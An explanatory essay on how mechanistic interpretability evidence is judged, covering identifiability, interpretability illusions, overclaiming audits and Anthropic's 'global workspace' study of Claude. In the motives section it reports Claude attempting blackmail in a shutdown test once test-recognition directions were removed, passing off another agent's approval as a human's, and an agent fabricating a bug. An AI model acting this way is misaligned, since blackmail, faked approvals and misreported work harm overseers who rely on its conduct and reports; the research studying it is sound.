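The two algorithms that check limits separately scored about 0.85 for interchange intervention accuracy, as high as Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. With a random rotation they scored about 0.50. The midpoint and interval algorithms peaked at around 0.72, compared with 0.60 for a random rotation. This is fairly good evidence that Alpaca checks the limits separately, and Wu and colleagues found that the result held when they varied the inputs and instructions. But the algorithms treat "the price is above the lower limit" as a single step, so they don't explain how Alpaca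 compares two prices, which is most of what the network has to do.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accordingly says that the practical aim for large models is *approximate* causal abstraction. Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, is more pessimistic. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, he wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that he didn't expect anyone to. He says the method's poor scores helped persuade his team to give up interpretability, and he thinks researchers should judge work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks. His standard is demanding, though, and someone who only wants to know whether Alpaca checks two limits doesn't need an account of the whole model.

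Giving up worst-case guarantees might make larger models easier to analyse. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing proofs about the worst that errors could do with arguments about what they typically do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see a similar preference in the emerging mathematical theory of how networks learn, which mostly aims to predict average behaviour accurately. They expect this theory and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, but list rigorous foundations for AI safety as a goal the theory has yet to reach. An average-case argument would offer less protection against a rare failure, such as a single prompt that makes a model behave dangerously.

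## Can different mechanisms fit the same evidence?

Two different algorithms can both agree with a network on every swap that an experimenter tries. An explanation is identifiable, in the sense that statisticians apply to quantities, if the available evidence singles out that explanation or one class of equivalent explanations. Identifiability can fail when two systems behave alike but work differently inside, because nobody can tell from their behaviour which mechanism each one has. It can also fail for a single system, even one open to complete inspection, if several incompatible explanations pass the same tests.

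### The lobster's stomach

A small cluster of neurons controls the movements of a lobster's stomach. One of its outputs, the pyloric rhythm, is a sequence of three bursts of activity that repeats about every one and a half seconds. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven connections. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each connection, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, which gave 20,250,000 circuits.

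They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters to decide which circuits worked. A circuit passed if it came within two standard deviations of the lobster average on all 15. Of the circuits tested, 452,516 passed, or 2.2 per cent. The passing circuits included every combination of model neurons, and nearly every connection ranged from absent to very strong across them. The team then picked groups of a few hundred circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10 per cent from a chosen example on every feature. Even within these groups, most connections varied over the full range.

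One connection was an exception. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, although the team had tried strengths up to 100. It is also weak in real animals. Someone who knew only the rhythm could therefore infer that this connection was weak, but very little about any other single connection.

The models leave out some cell types and treat each neuron as a single compartment. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. Experiments show that real circuits also vary, though much less than the simulated ones. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the important quantities differ two- to sixfold between animals.

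Disturbing the circuit can reveal these differences, whereas observing more behaviour of the same kind would not. According to Marder, crabs cope well with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes make the rhythm collapse and expose differences that can't be seen in the normal rhythm. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes a gentler disturbance. Injecting current into a circuit shifts the timing of its rhythm, which reveals how strongly its neurons are connected.

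### Two ways to add on a clock

Artificial networks can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed does modular addition by adding angles, which requires it to multiply cosines and sines. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks learn another method.

Imagine the numbers on an ordinary 12-hour clock. Mark the two numbers to be added and find the point halfway between them. For 2 and 4, this point lies in the direction of 3. Every pair that adds up to 6 on the clock has its midpoint somewhere on the line from 3 to 9, so a network can find the sum by finding the right line. In symbols, if the numbers are at angles $\theta$ and $\phi$, the midpoint is

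$$\cos\left(\frac{\theta-\phi}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta+\phi}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta+\phi}{2}\right)$$

The second factor gives the line, and the first gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 3 + 3 the distance is 1, and for 1 + 5 it is 0.5. For 0 + 6 it is 0, so the method fails because the midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. A network can avoid this problem by using several frequencies, because a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't opposite on another.

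Both methods can give the right answer every time, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the scores behind the answers do. At frequency $k$, the midpoint method takes the score that adding angles would give and multiplies it by

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|$$

so its confidence depends on the difference between the numbers as well as their sum. Zhong and colleagues found the midpoint method in networks whose attention gave both numbers equal weight, and the other method in networks with ordinary attention. Small changes to the design or the starting weights could change which method a network learned, and some networks used both in parallel.

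So an explanation of one network may be wrong about another with the same training data and accuracy. Whether the two networks count as having different mechanisms also depends on the level of description. Both represent numbers as points on circles and select the answer that fits best, so an explanation at that level of detail would be true of both.

### 45,000 readings of one tiny network

Looking inside was enough to tell the two kinds of adding network apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether it is always enough. They used networks so small that they could check a very large share of the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A designer could build this function as "either input, but not both"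 or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among many other ways. The researchers wanted to know which of these the network uses, and where.

The team tried both of the usual strategies. They first looked for a circuit by deleting parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 sub-networks that still gave the right answers by themselves. They then tried to interpret each remaining neuron as a logical operation, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or about 45,500 in total. For the other strategy, they started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to match variables to neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

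One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. If a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If she sets the threshold at 1.5, it computes "and". Saying that the neuron counts the active inputs is more accurate than either label, but an explanation that keeps every distinction in the activations will end up close to a copy of the network.

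In further experiments, larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the team found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

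These counts depend on the standards that Méloux and colleagues applied. They allowed only variables with two values, and they accepted any circuit that gave the right outputs when the rest of the network was removed. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore differ only by a connection that does nothing. Others may be real alternatives within a redundant network, in which case they don't conflict, and the correct explanation is that the network has spare circuits. A circuit would fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 if the network could do the task equally well without it. Disagreements about what a single circuit computes are harder to dismiss, because the competing explanations involve the same parts and differ only in the algorithm.

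Nobody can repeat this enumeration on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be less serious in these models, but think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

### A patch that opens a dormant route

A successful patch usually suggests that the patched activation carries the information in question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a patch can also succeed by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden neurons with activations

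$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x)$$

and its output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The third neuron passes the input on. The first holds a copy but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes the activations from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the third neuron had been patched, although the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch moved information about the source from the disconnected neuron into the dormant one.

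Both ingredients are common in transformers. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the sentences about Mary and John, using pairs that mention the two names in opposite orders. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes the order. Swapping the order information should make the model prefer the wrong name.

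| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly increased the correct name's lead, so the layer doesn't seem to pass on the order of the names normally. Yet patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the lead. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the output eliminated most of this effect, as in the copying network. The direction in the residual stream didn't lose most of its effect in the same test.

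The argument also applies to edited facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a factual edit, such as one that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third neuron of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so by this check even the right answer would be an illusion. They also argue that the network can be described in more than one way, since one can write copying as $x - x + x$. In GPT-2, they regard a direction that changes 4 per cent of answers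 as the result of a failed search.

They are right about the check, and a large drop shouldn't be enough to reject a direction. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the division into active and dormant neurons is artificial in the copying network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles. But the result for the whole layer in GPT-2 is separate evidence, and it suggests that the patched direction shows what the layer *could* do. Craver's requirement that experiments match excludes such a route from the normal mechanism, because ordinary inputs don't produce the change that affects the output. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model's answers.

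### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations to match activations to an algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction permits maps of any complexity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, *any* algorithm for a task matches *any* network that does it, for every intervention built from real inputs. The proof assumes that:

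- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a unique activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input and calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the same output as the algorithm would. A researcher using the test would then attribute the map's computation to the network. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions hold approximately for real language models, though not always exactly.

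Their experiments also dropped the last assumption. They used flexible, reversible neural networks as maps, and an algorithm for the Mary and John task with one variable for the order of the names. The algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, though less well. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that these networks use the algorithm.

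The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, the score was low. In another task, an algorithm that stores the first input stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Testing on new kinds of input therefore catches some false matches, and so does running the same search on a network with random weights. Researchers use similar checks in work on probes.

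The theorem does not apply when only linear maps are allowed. In the largest Pythia model the team studied, the score with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. This is some reason to trust the linear results, including the finding that Alpaca checks two price limits separately. But the restriction assumes that networks store information along directions, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no general rule for choosing how complex a map may be. They recommend using linear maps when a researcher has independent reasons to expect linear storage, and otherwise reporting how accuracy changes with complexity.

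### Do papers claim too much?

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They placed both on the rungs of Pearl's causal ladder and recorded a gap if the wording could imply stronger evidence than the method provides. For example, "the model encodes X" has a gap if the only evidence is a probe, and so does "the circuit" if activation patching has found one circuit that works without ruling out others. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 per cent had a gap, with a 95 per cent interval of 44 to 63 per cent.

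Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main figures under human supervision. When seven models, including Opus, classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. People also checked 43 claims against the original papers, and 84 per cent of them needed no correction. The sample wasn't random, and the scoring ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes".

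The result also depends on how one reads a few common words. Excusing claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the" lowers the figure to 47.0 per cent. The paper's scoring rules put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but its checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung. Joshi and colleagues say they measured how readers might take the wording, not whether the findings are reliable. One of the papers with gaps describes an algorithm that several other groups have confirmed.

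Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out a mechanism, such as the assumption that a patch doesn't open a dormant route. None of ten well-known papers had a section on this, although six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them.

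In a larger set of 30 papers, two people again recorded no such section, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the full text contained one. They agreed little on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also judged that 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how they settled disagreements, treated a good score for a property such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim.

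The two audits are better evidence of imprecise writing habits than of how common the problem is. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if it failed, as economists often do. They acknowledge that this could become boilerplate.

### Claiming less, or accepting several explanations

If several explanations survive, a researcher can claim only what they have in common. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Someone who can only look at a filing or weigh it can't tell which of the two it is, and so should say only that it is either magnetised or not. Someone with a magnet can tell which. For the simulated lobster circuits, a researcher could defend the claims that one connection is weak and that the pacemaker neuron largely sets the speed of the rhythm, since both hold across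 nearly all the circuits that work.

Mathematical results sometimes specify how wide a range of explanations still fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of sparse autoencoder, trained on pairs of texts, that provably recovers the concepts that differ between them, but not their order or scale. The guarantee requires the concepts to vary in enough different combinations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, adding more of the same data will not separate them. Even a feature that the method recovers uniquely might play no part in the model's computation.

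How much ambiguity a researcher can accept depends on their purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may require finding only the group of dimensions that contains a family of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the concepts within that family.

Others question whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. If researchers want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand how the network works should require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, and should justify whatever it omits. They doubt that simplicity can determine which explanation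 to choose, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron.

Joshi and colleagues object that usefulness depends on identifiability more than this suggests. The two formulations of mechanics always make the same predictions, but two explanations of a network may do so only on the prompts that someone has tested. Suppose one explanation of a refusal is that the model detects harmful intent, and another is that it detects certain words. Both could predict its behaviour on thousands of ordinary requests, yet make different predictions about a harmful request that avoids those words. A developer who has to rely on the refusal needs to know which explanation is right, and testing more ordinary requests won't help to decide.

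## What evidence justifies giving a mechanism a psychological name?

One explanation of a refusal is that the model detects harmful intent, and another is that it detects certain words. These may be competing names for the same direction in the model's activations. An experiment can locate the direction and show what it affects, but a researcher still has to choose what to call it. A name like "honesty", "planning" or "workspace" implies how a component will behave in untested cases, so choosing one requires interpretation, even in mechanistic research.

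Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that his colleagues would write a procedure, call it UNDERSTAND and then assume that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead, to see whether its programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

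Programmers in 1976 knew what steps their procedures carried out, but interpretability researchers find a component first and name it afterwards, often using a language model. The model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label, which scores well if it helps to predict where else the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions with random weights. In many comparisons, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones.

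As with probes, a random network can do well because it preserves much of its input. One of its features might be active mainly on the word "honest", and "honesty" would then accurately label the texts that activate it. The control shows that a good average score isn't evidence that training produced the features, or that the network computes anything with them. It doesn't show that labels for trained networks are wrong. Most people would also take "honesty" to describe what a feature *does*, but the features behind Tiwari and colleagues' truth probe mainly made the model more likely to answer "True".

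### A workspace in Claude?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) chose a more ambitious name, "global workspace", for a small set of representations in Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they report that this set behaves like the global workspace that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access. People have conscious access to information if they can report it, reason with it and use it to decide what to do. For example, they have conscious access to the meaning of a sentence they are reading, but not to the muscle adjustments that keep them upright.

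Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe global workspace theory, which they helped develop. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The workspace holds very little at once, so possible contents compete to enter it. The winner enters suddenly and completely, an event neuroscientists call ignition.

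Since people can usually report what they are conscious of, Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for representations that Claude could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the effect of a small change in an activation on the network's last layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. The team averaged over tokens and over 1,000 pieces of text, because the effect in a single text would depend too much on what that text was about. They then computed

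$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where "norm" rescales the activation and $W_U$ is the matrix that Claude uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the words that an activation tends to make Claude say, now or later.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. "J-space" is the team's name for the set of activations that a few of these directions can combine to form. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations.

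### Swapping a spider for an ant

The lens is certain to find directions that influence what Claude says, but Claude may not reason with them. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping pairs of words. For each swap, they exchanged the amounts of activation along the two words' directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude answered 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model seems to take two steps, because swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This is evidence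 against the possibility that the swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

Claude also represents spiders in ways that the lens doesn't show. To compare these with the representations it does show, the team found directions for concepts by subtracting averages, as others had done for refusal, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They tried swapping each part in one task where Claude thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it, and in another where it answered two-step questions.

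| What the team swapped | New item among Claude's top five answers | Two-step answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept's variation in the first task and roughly 10 to 15 per cent in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by changing the J-space at later layers.

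A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

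Claude could also change what was in its J-space on request. When the team asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence and the lens showed "orange". A concept appeared less often when Claude was asked to ignore it than when Claude was asked to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned. People have the same trouble when they try not to think of a white bear.

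### What Claude can do without the J-space

According to the theory, well-practised tasks don't need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, including continuing the passage, which didn't depend on it.

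Claude also has to keep track of a line's length to know where to break it. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. They appeared when the team asked how long the line was, and a swap then changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Claude broke the line.

In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words Claude was likely to say next. In the strongest version, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Claude could still judge sentiment and grammar, find answers in a passage, pick the odd one out and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell less when Claude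 could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

This pattern only partly fits the theory. Claude got much worse at trivia questions, which mostly need recall, but hardly any worse at picking the odd one out, which seems to need deliberate comparison. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that a model's automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it. But then "automatic tasks bypass the workspace" would be true by definition, so it couldn't count as evidence for a workspace.

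### Tests from the study of human consciousness

Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the discovery a landmark. They accept parallels in reportability, limited capacity, broad connections to the rest of the network, flexible use, and the division between deliberate and automatic processing. They also list differences. They expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its neurons with everything else. Loops between brain areas sustain activity in the workspace, but information passes through a transformer's layers only once per token. Later layers and the text Claude has already written may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

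Dehaene and Naccache asked for several experiments that neuroscientists use on people, and the Anthropic team ran versions of some of them.

**Ignition.** If entry to the workspace is all-or-none, a gradual change in the input should produce a sudden change inside it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of two,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the lists of numbers with which the network first represents each name. In early layers the activation followed $\alpha$ roughly in proportion. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

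Several directions can belong to one idea, so twenty-five active directions can represent fewer than twenty-five ideas. Twenty-five had seemed too many because people can hold only three or four items in working memory. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer.

People can unconsciously learn that a tone predicts a puff of air if the two overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. In a version of this test for Claude, "violin" at the start of a sequence meant that "river" would come last. Preliminary results indicate that blocking the J-space made Claude worse at predicting "river" when other words separated it from "violin", but not when the two were adjacent.

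Claude read about a trip that included croissants and the Louvre. In some trials it had to name the country, and in others it had to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the workspace hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it name France about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid it.

Dehaene and Naccache would also like a test in which people hear many sequences such as AAAAB. The final B breaks the local pattern every time. The brain registers this break even in sleep or coma, but learning to expect the whole sequence seems to require consciousness.

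### Would a plainer name do as well?

A psychological name is justified if it predicts what new interventions will do when a neutral description wouldn't. "Planning" passes this test in one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments. Claude followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before Claude had begun the second line. The neutral description, that the rhyme is decodable early, predicts nothing about the other words. If Claude plans the line, the words leading up to the rhyme should depend on the rhyme. When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the word before the rhyme had changed as well.

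"Workspace" is harder to justify, because its neutral rivals predict more. The simplest rival describes the J-space as a set of directions that make certain words more likely. It predicts that swapping "soccer" for "rugby" will change the sport Claude names, but not that swapping "spider" for "ant" will change the number of legs it gives. Neel Nanda offers a better rival in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's collection of invited responses. He uses "cognitive space" to mean a shared store of intermediate results. A network that reasons in several steps has to keep such results somewhere, and a standard format lets many later parts use them. This account predicts the spider and France findings without any theory of consciousness.

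The case for using the theory's name has to rest on predictions that go beyond those of a shared store. The delay and avoidance experiments are the best evidence so far. Dehaene and Naccache proposed such tests before anyone had the results, and a shared store gives little reason to expect that removing "France" would impair avoidance but spare naming. The evidence for ignition is weaker. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that a model given an ambiguous input will commit to one interpretation at some point, with or without a workspace.

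The evidence for broadcasting has a similar problem. The MLPs amplify lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but Patrick Butlin and colleagues point out in their invited response that some of this influence is to be expected, because the lens selects directions for their large effects. They think the experiments strongly support a privileged set of representations, but they are less sure that these form a single, unified stream. They also note that nobody has shown that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules for a workspace to connect.

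Hoel's main objection is that the whole account rests on reportability. If being conscious means being available for report, no report could conflict with the theory, so the theory is unfalsifiable. This is a serious objection to treating the J-space as a detector of consciousness. It has less force against the claims about function, which the experiments could have refuted if, for instance, Claude had switched to writing French or kept answering 8.

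It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond Claude. Nanda's team tried to reproduce them on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Reading and swapping intermediate words worked for prompts in other languages, but the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. For two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word, so Qwen may not have needed two steps. Sonnet 4.5's layers divide sharply into three blocks, with the workspace in the middle. The division was less clear in Qwen, and Hoel cites an early outside analysis that found no sharp division in a range of open models.

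### Reading motives from a list of words

Naming a mechanism after a motive requires particular care, because the lens provides words without showing how they relate to each other. The words "fake" and "fraud" appeared when Claude recognised that someone had fabricated search results, and also when Claude itself passed off another AI agent's approval as a human's. Calling the direction for "fake" *deceptive intent* would fit the second case but not the first.

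A later study of open models supports this caution. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two models navigate simple grids. Probes predicted the next move better at positions where the lens gave the most weight to words about direction. In one model, a linear probe trained at random positions was right 75 per cent of the time at these positions and 66 per cent elsewhere. But the lens's own top-ranked move was right only 27 per cent of the time in one model and 33 per cent in the other, against 25 per cent for guessing. The lens showed that the models were dealing with directions, but it was little help in predicting which one they would choose.

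Interventions can help identify a motive if they exclude simpler explanations. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped keep Claude from blackmail. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real, but notes that the edit also makes Claude less likely to *write* that it is being tested, and that what it writes affects what it does next. The share of runs in which Claude wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent.

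A similar difficulty arises with "honesty". The team trained Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then reported more honestly, even without an interruption, on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is fully dishonest. Removing 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. The improvement therefore depended on directions with fitting names. But Nanda considers this weak evidence for the workspace account, since researchers could have derived the same training from several other theories of language models.

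### Access and experience

Even if "workspace" is the right name, it concerns access to information. Ned Block, the philosopher who imagined the lookup table, called this access consciousness in 1995 and distinguished it from phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it feels like to be in it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the two occur together, and Anthropic acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Readers could easily miss the distinction, since the research paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, according to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

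Dehaene and Naccache doubt that there is anything further to explain. On their theory, being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, and they expect the supposed mystery of experience to disappear as scientists learn how conscious information is processed. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain. They point out that researchers built the theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, so it could leave out conditions that every human brain meets, such as having living cells or a body to regulate. They still think the results should make phenomenal consciousness in language models modestly more likely.

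Claude's descriptions of its own experience don't settle whether a mechanism deserves a psychological name. When Gurnee and colleagues blocked part of the J-space while Claude narrated its stream of consciousness, its language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described how an imaginary person felt while waiting by the phone for bad news. Both results would be expected if the J-space helps Claude write about experience, so the first result doesn't show that the researchers removed an experience Claude was reporting.

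## Which methods do best when their answers can be checked?

Researchers can test a method on a machine that engineers designed and fully understand, then compare the resulting explanation with how the machine works. They can't check an explanation of a brain or a large language model this way, because nobody has a complete account of either.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate each one. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons and three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours. They recorded the whole simulated chip while it started each game, then analysed the recordings as neuroscientists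 would.

Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which each store one byte. The adder is made of smaller adders for single binary digits, those of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

### A Donkey Kong transistor

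Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. The chip has no parts for particular games, so a neuroscientist who called one of these a Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong.

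Each lesion is an intervention, and it correctly shows that the game doesn't start without that transistor. But as with the songbirds' Nif, it would be a mistake to infer a part's role from its causal relevance. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, at every step. Neuroscientists likewise rarely have a task that uses only one of the brain's abilities.

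The correlational methods went wrong in different ways. In one analysis, a few transistors switched on much more often at certain levels of brightness in the pixel that the chip had just displayed. A brain cell that behaved this way would look tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they plotted had no direct connection with pixel brightness. The correlation probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

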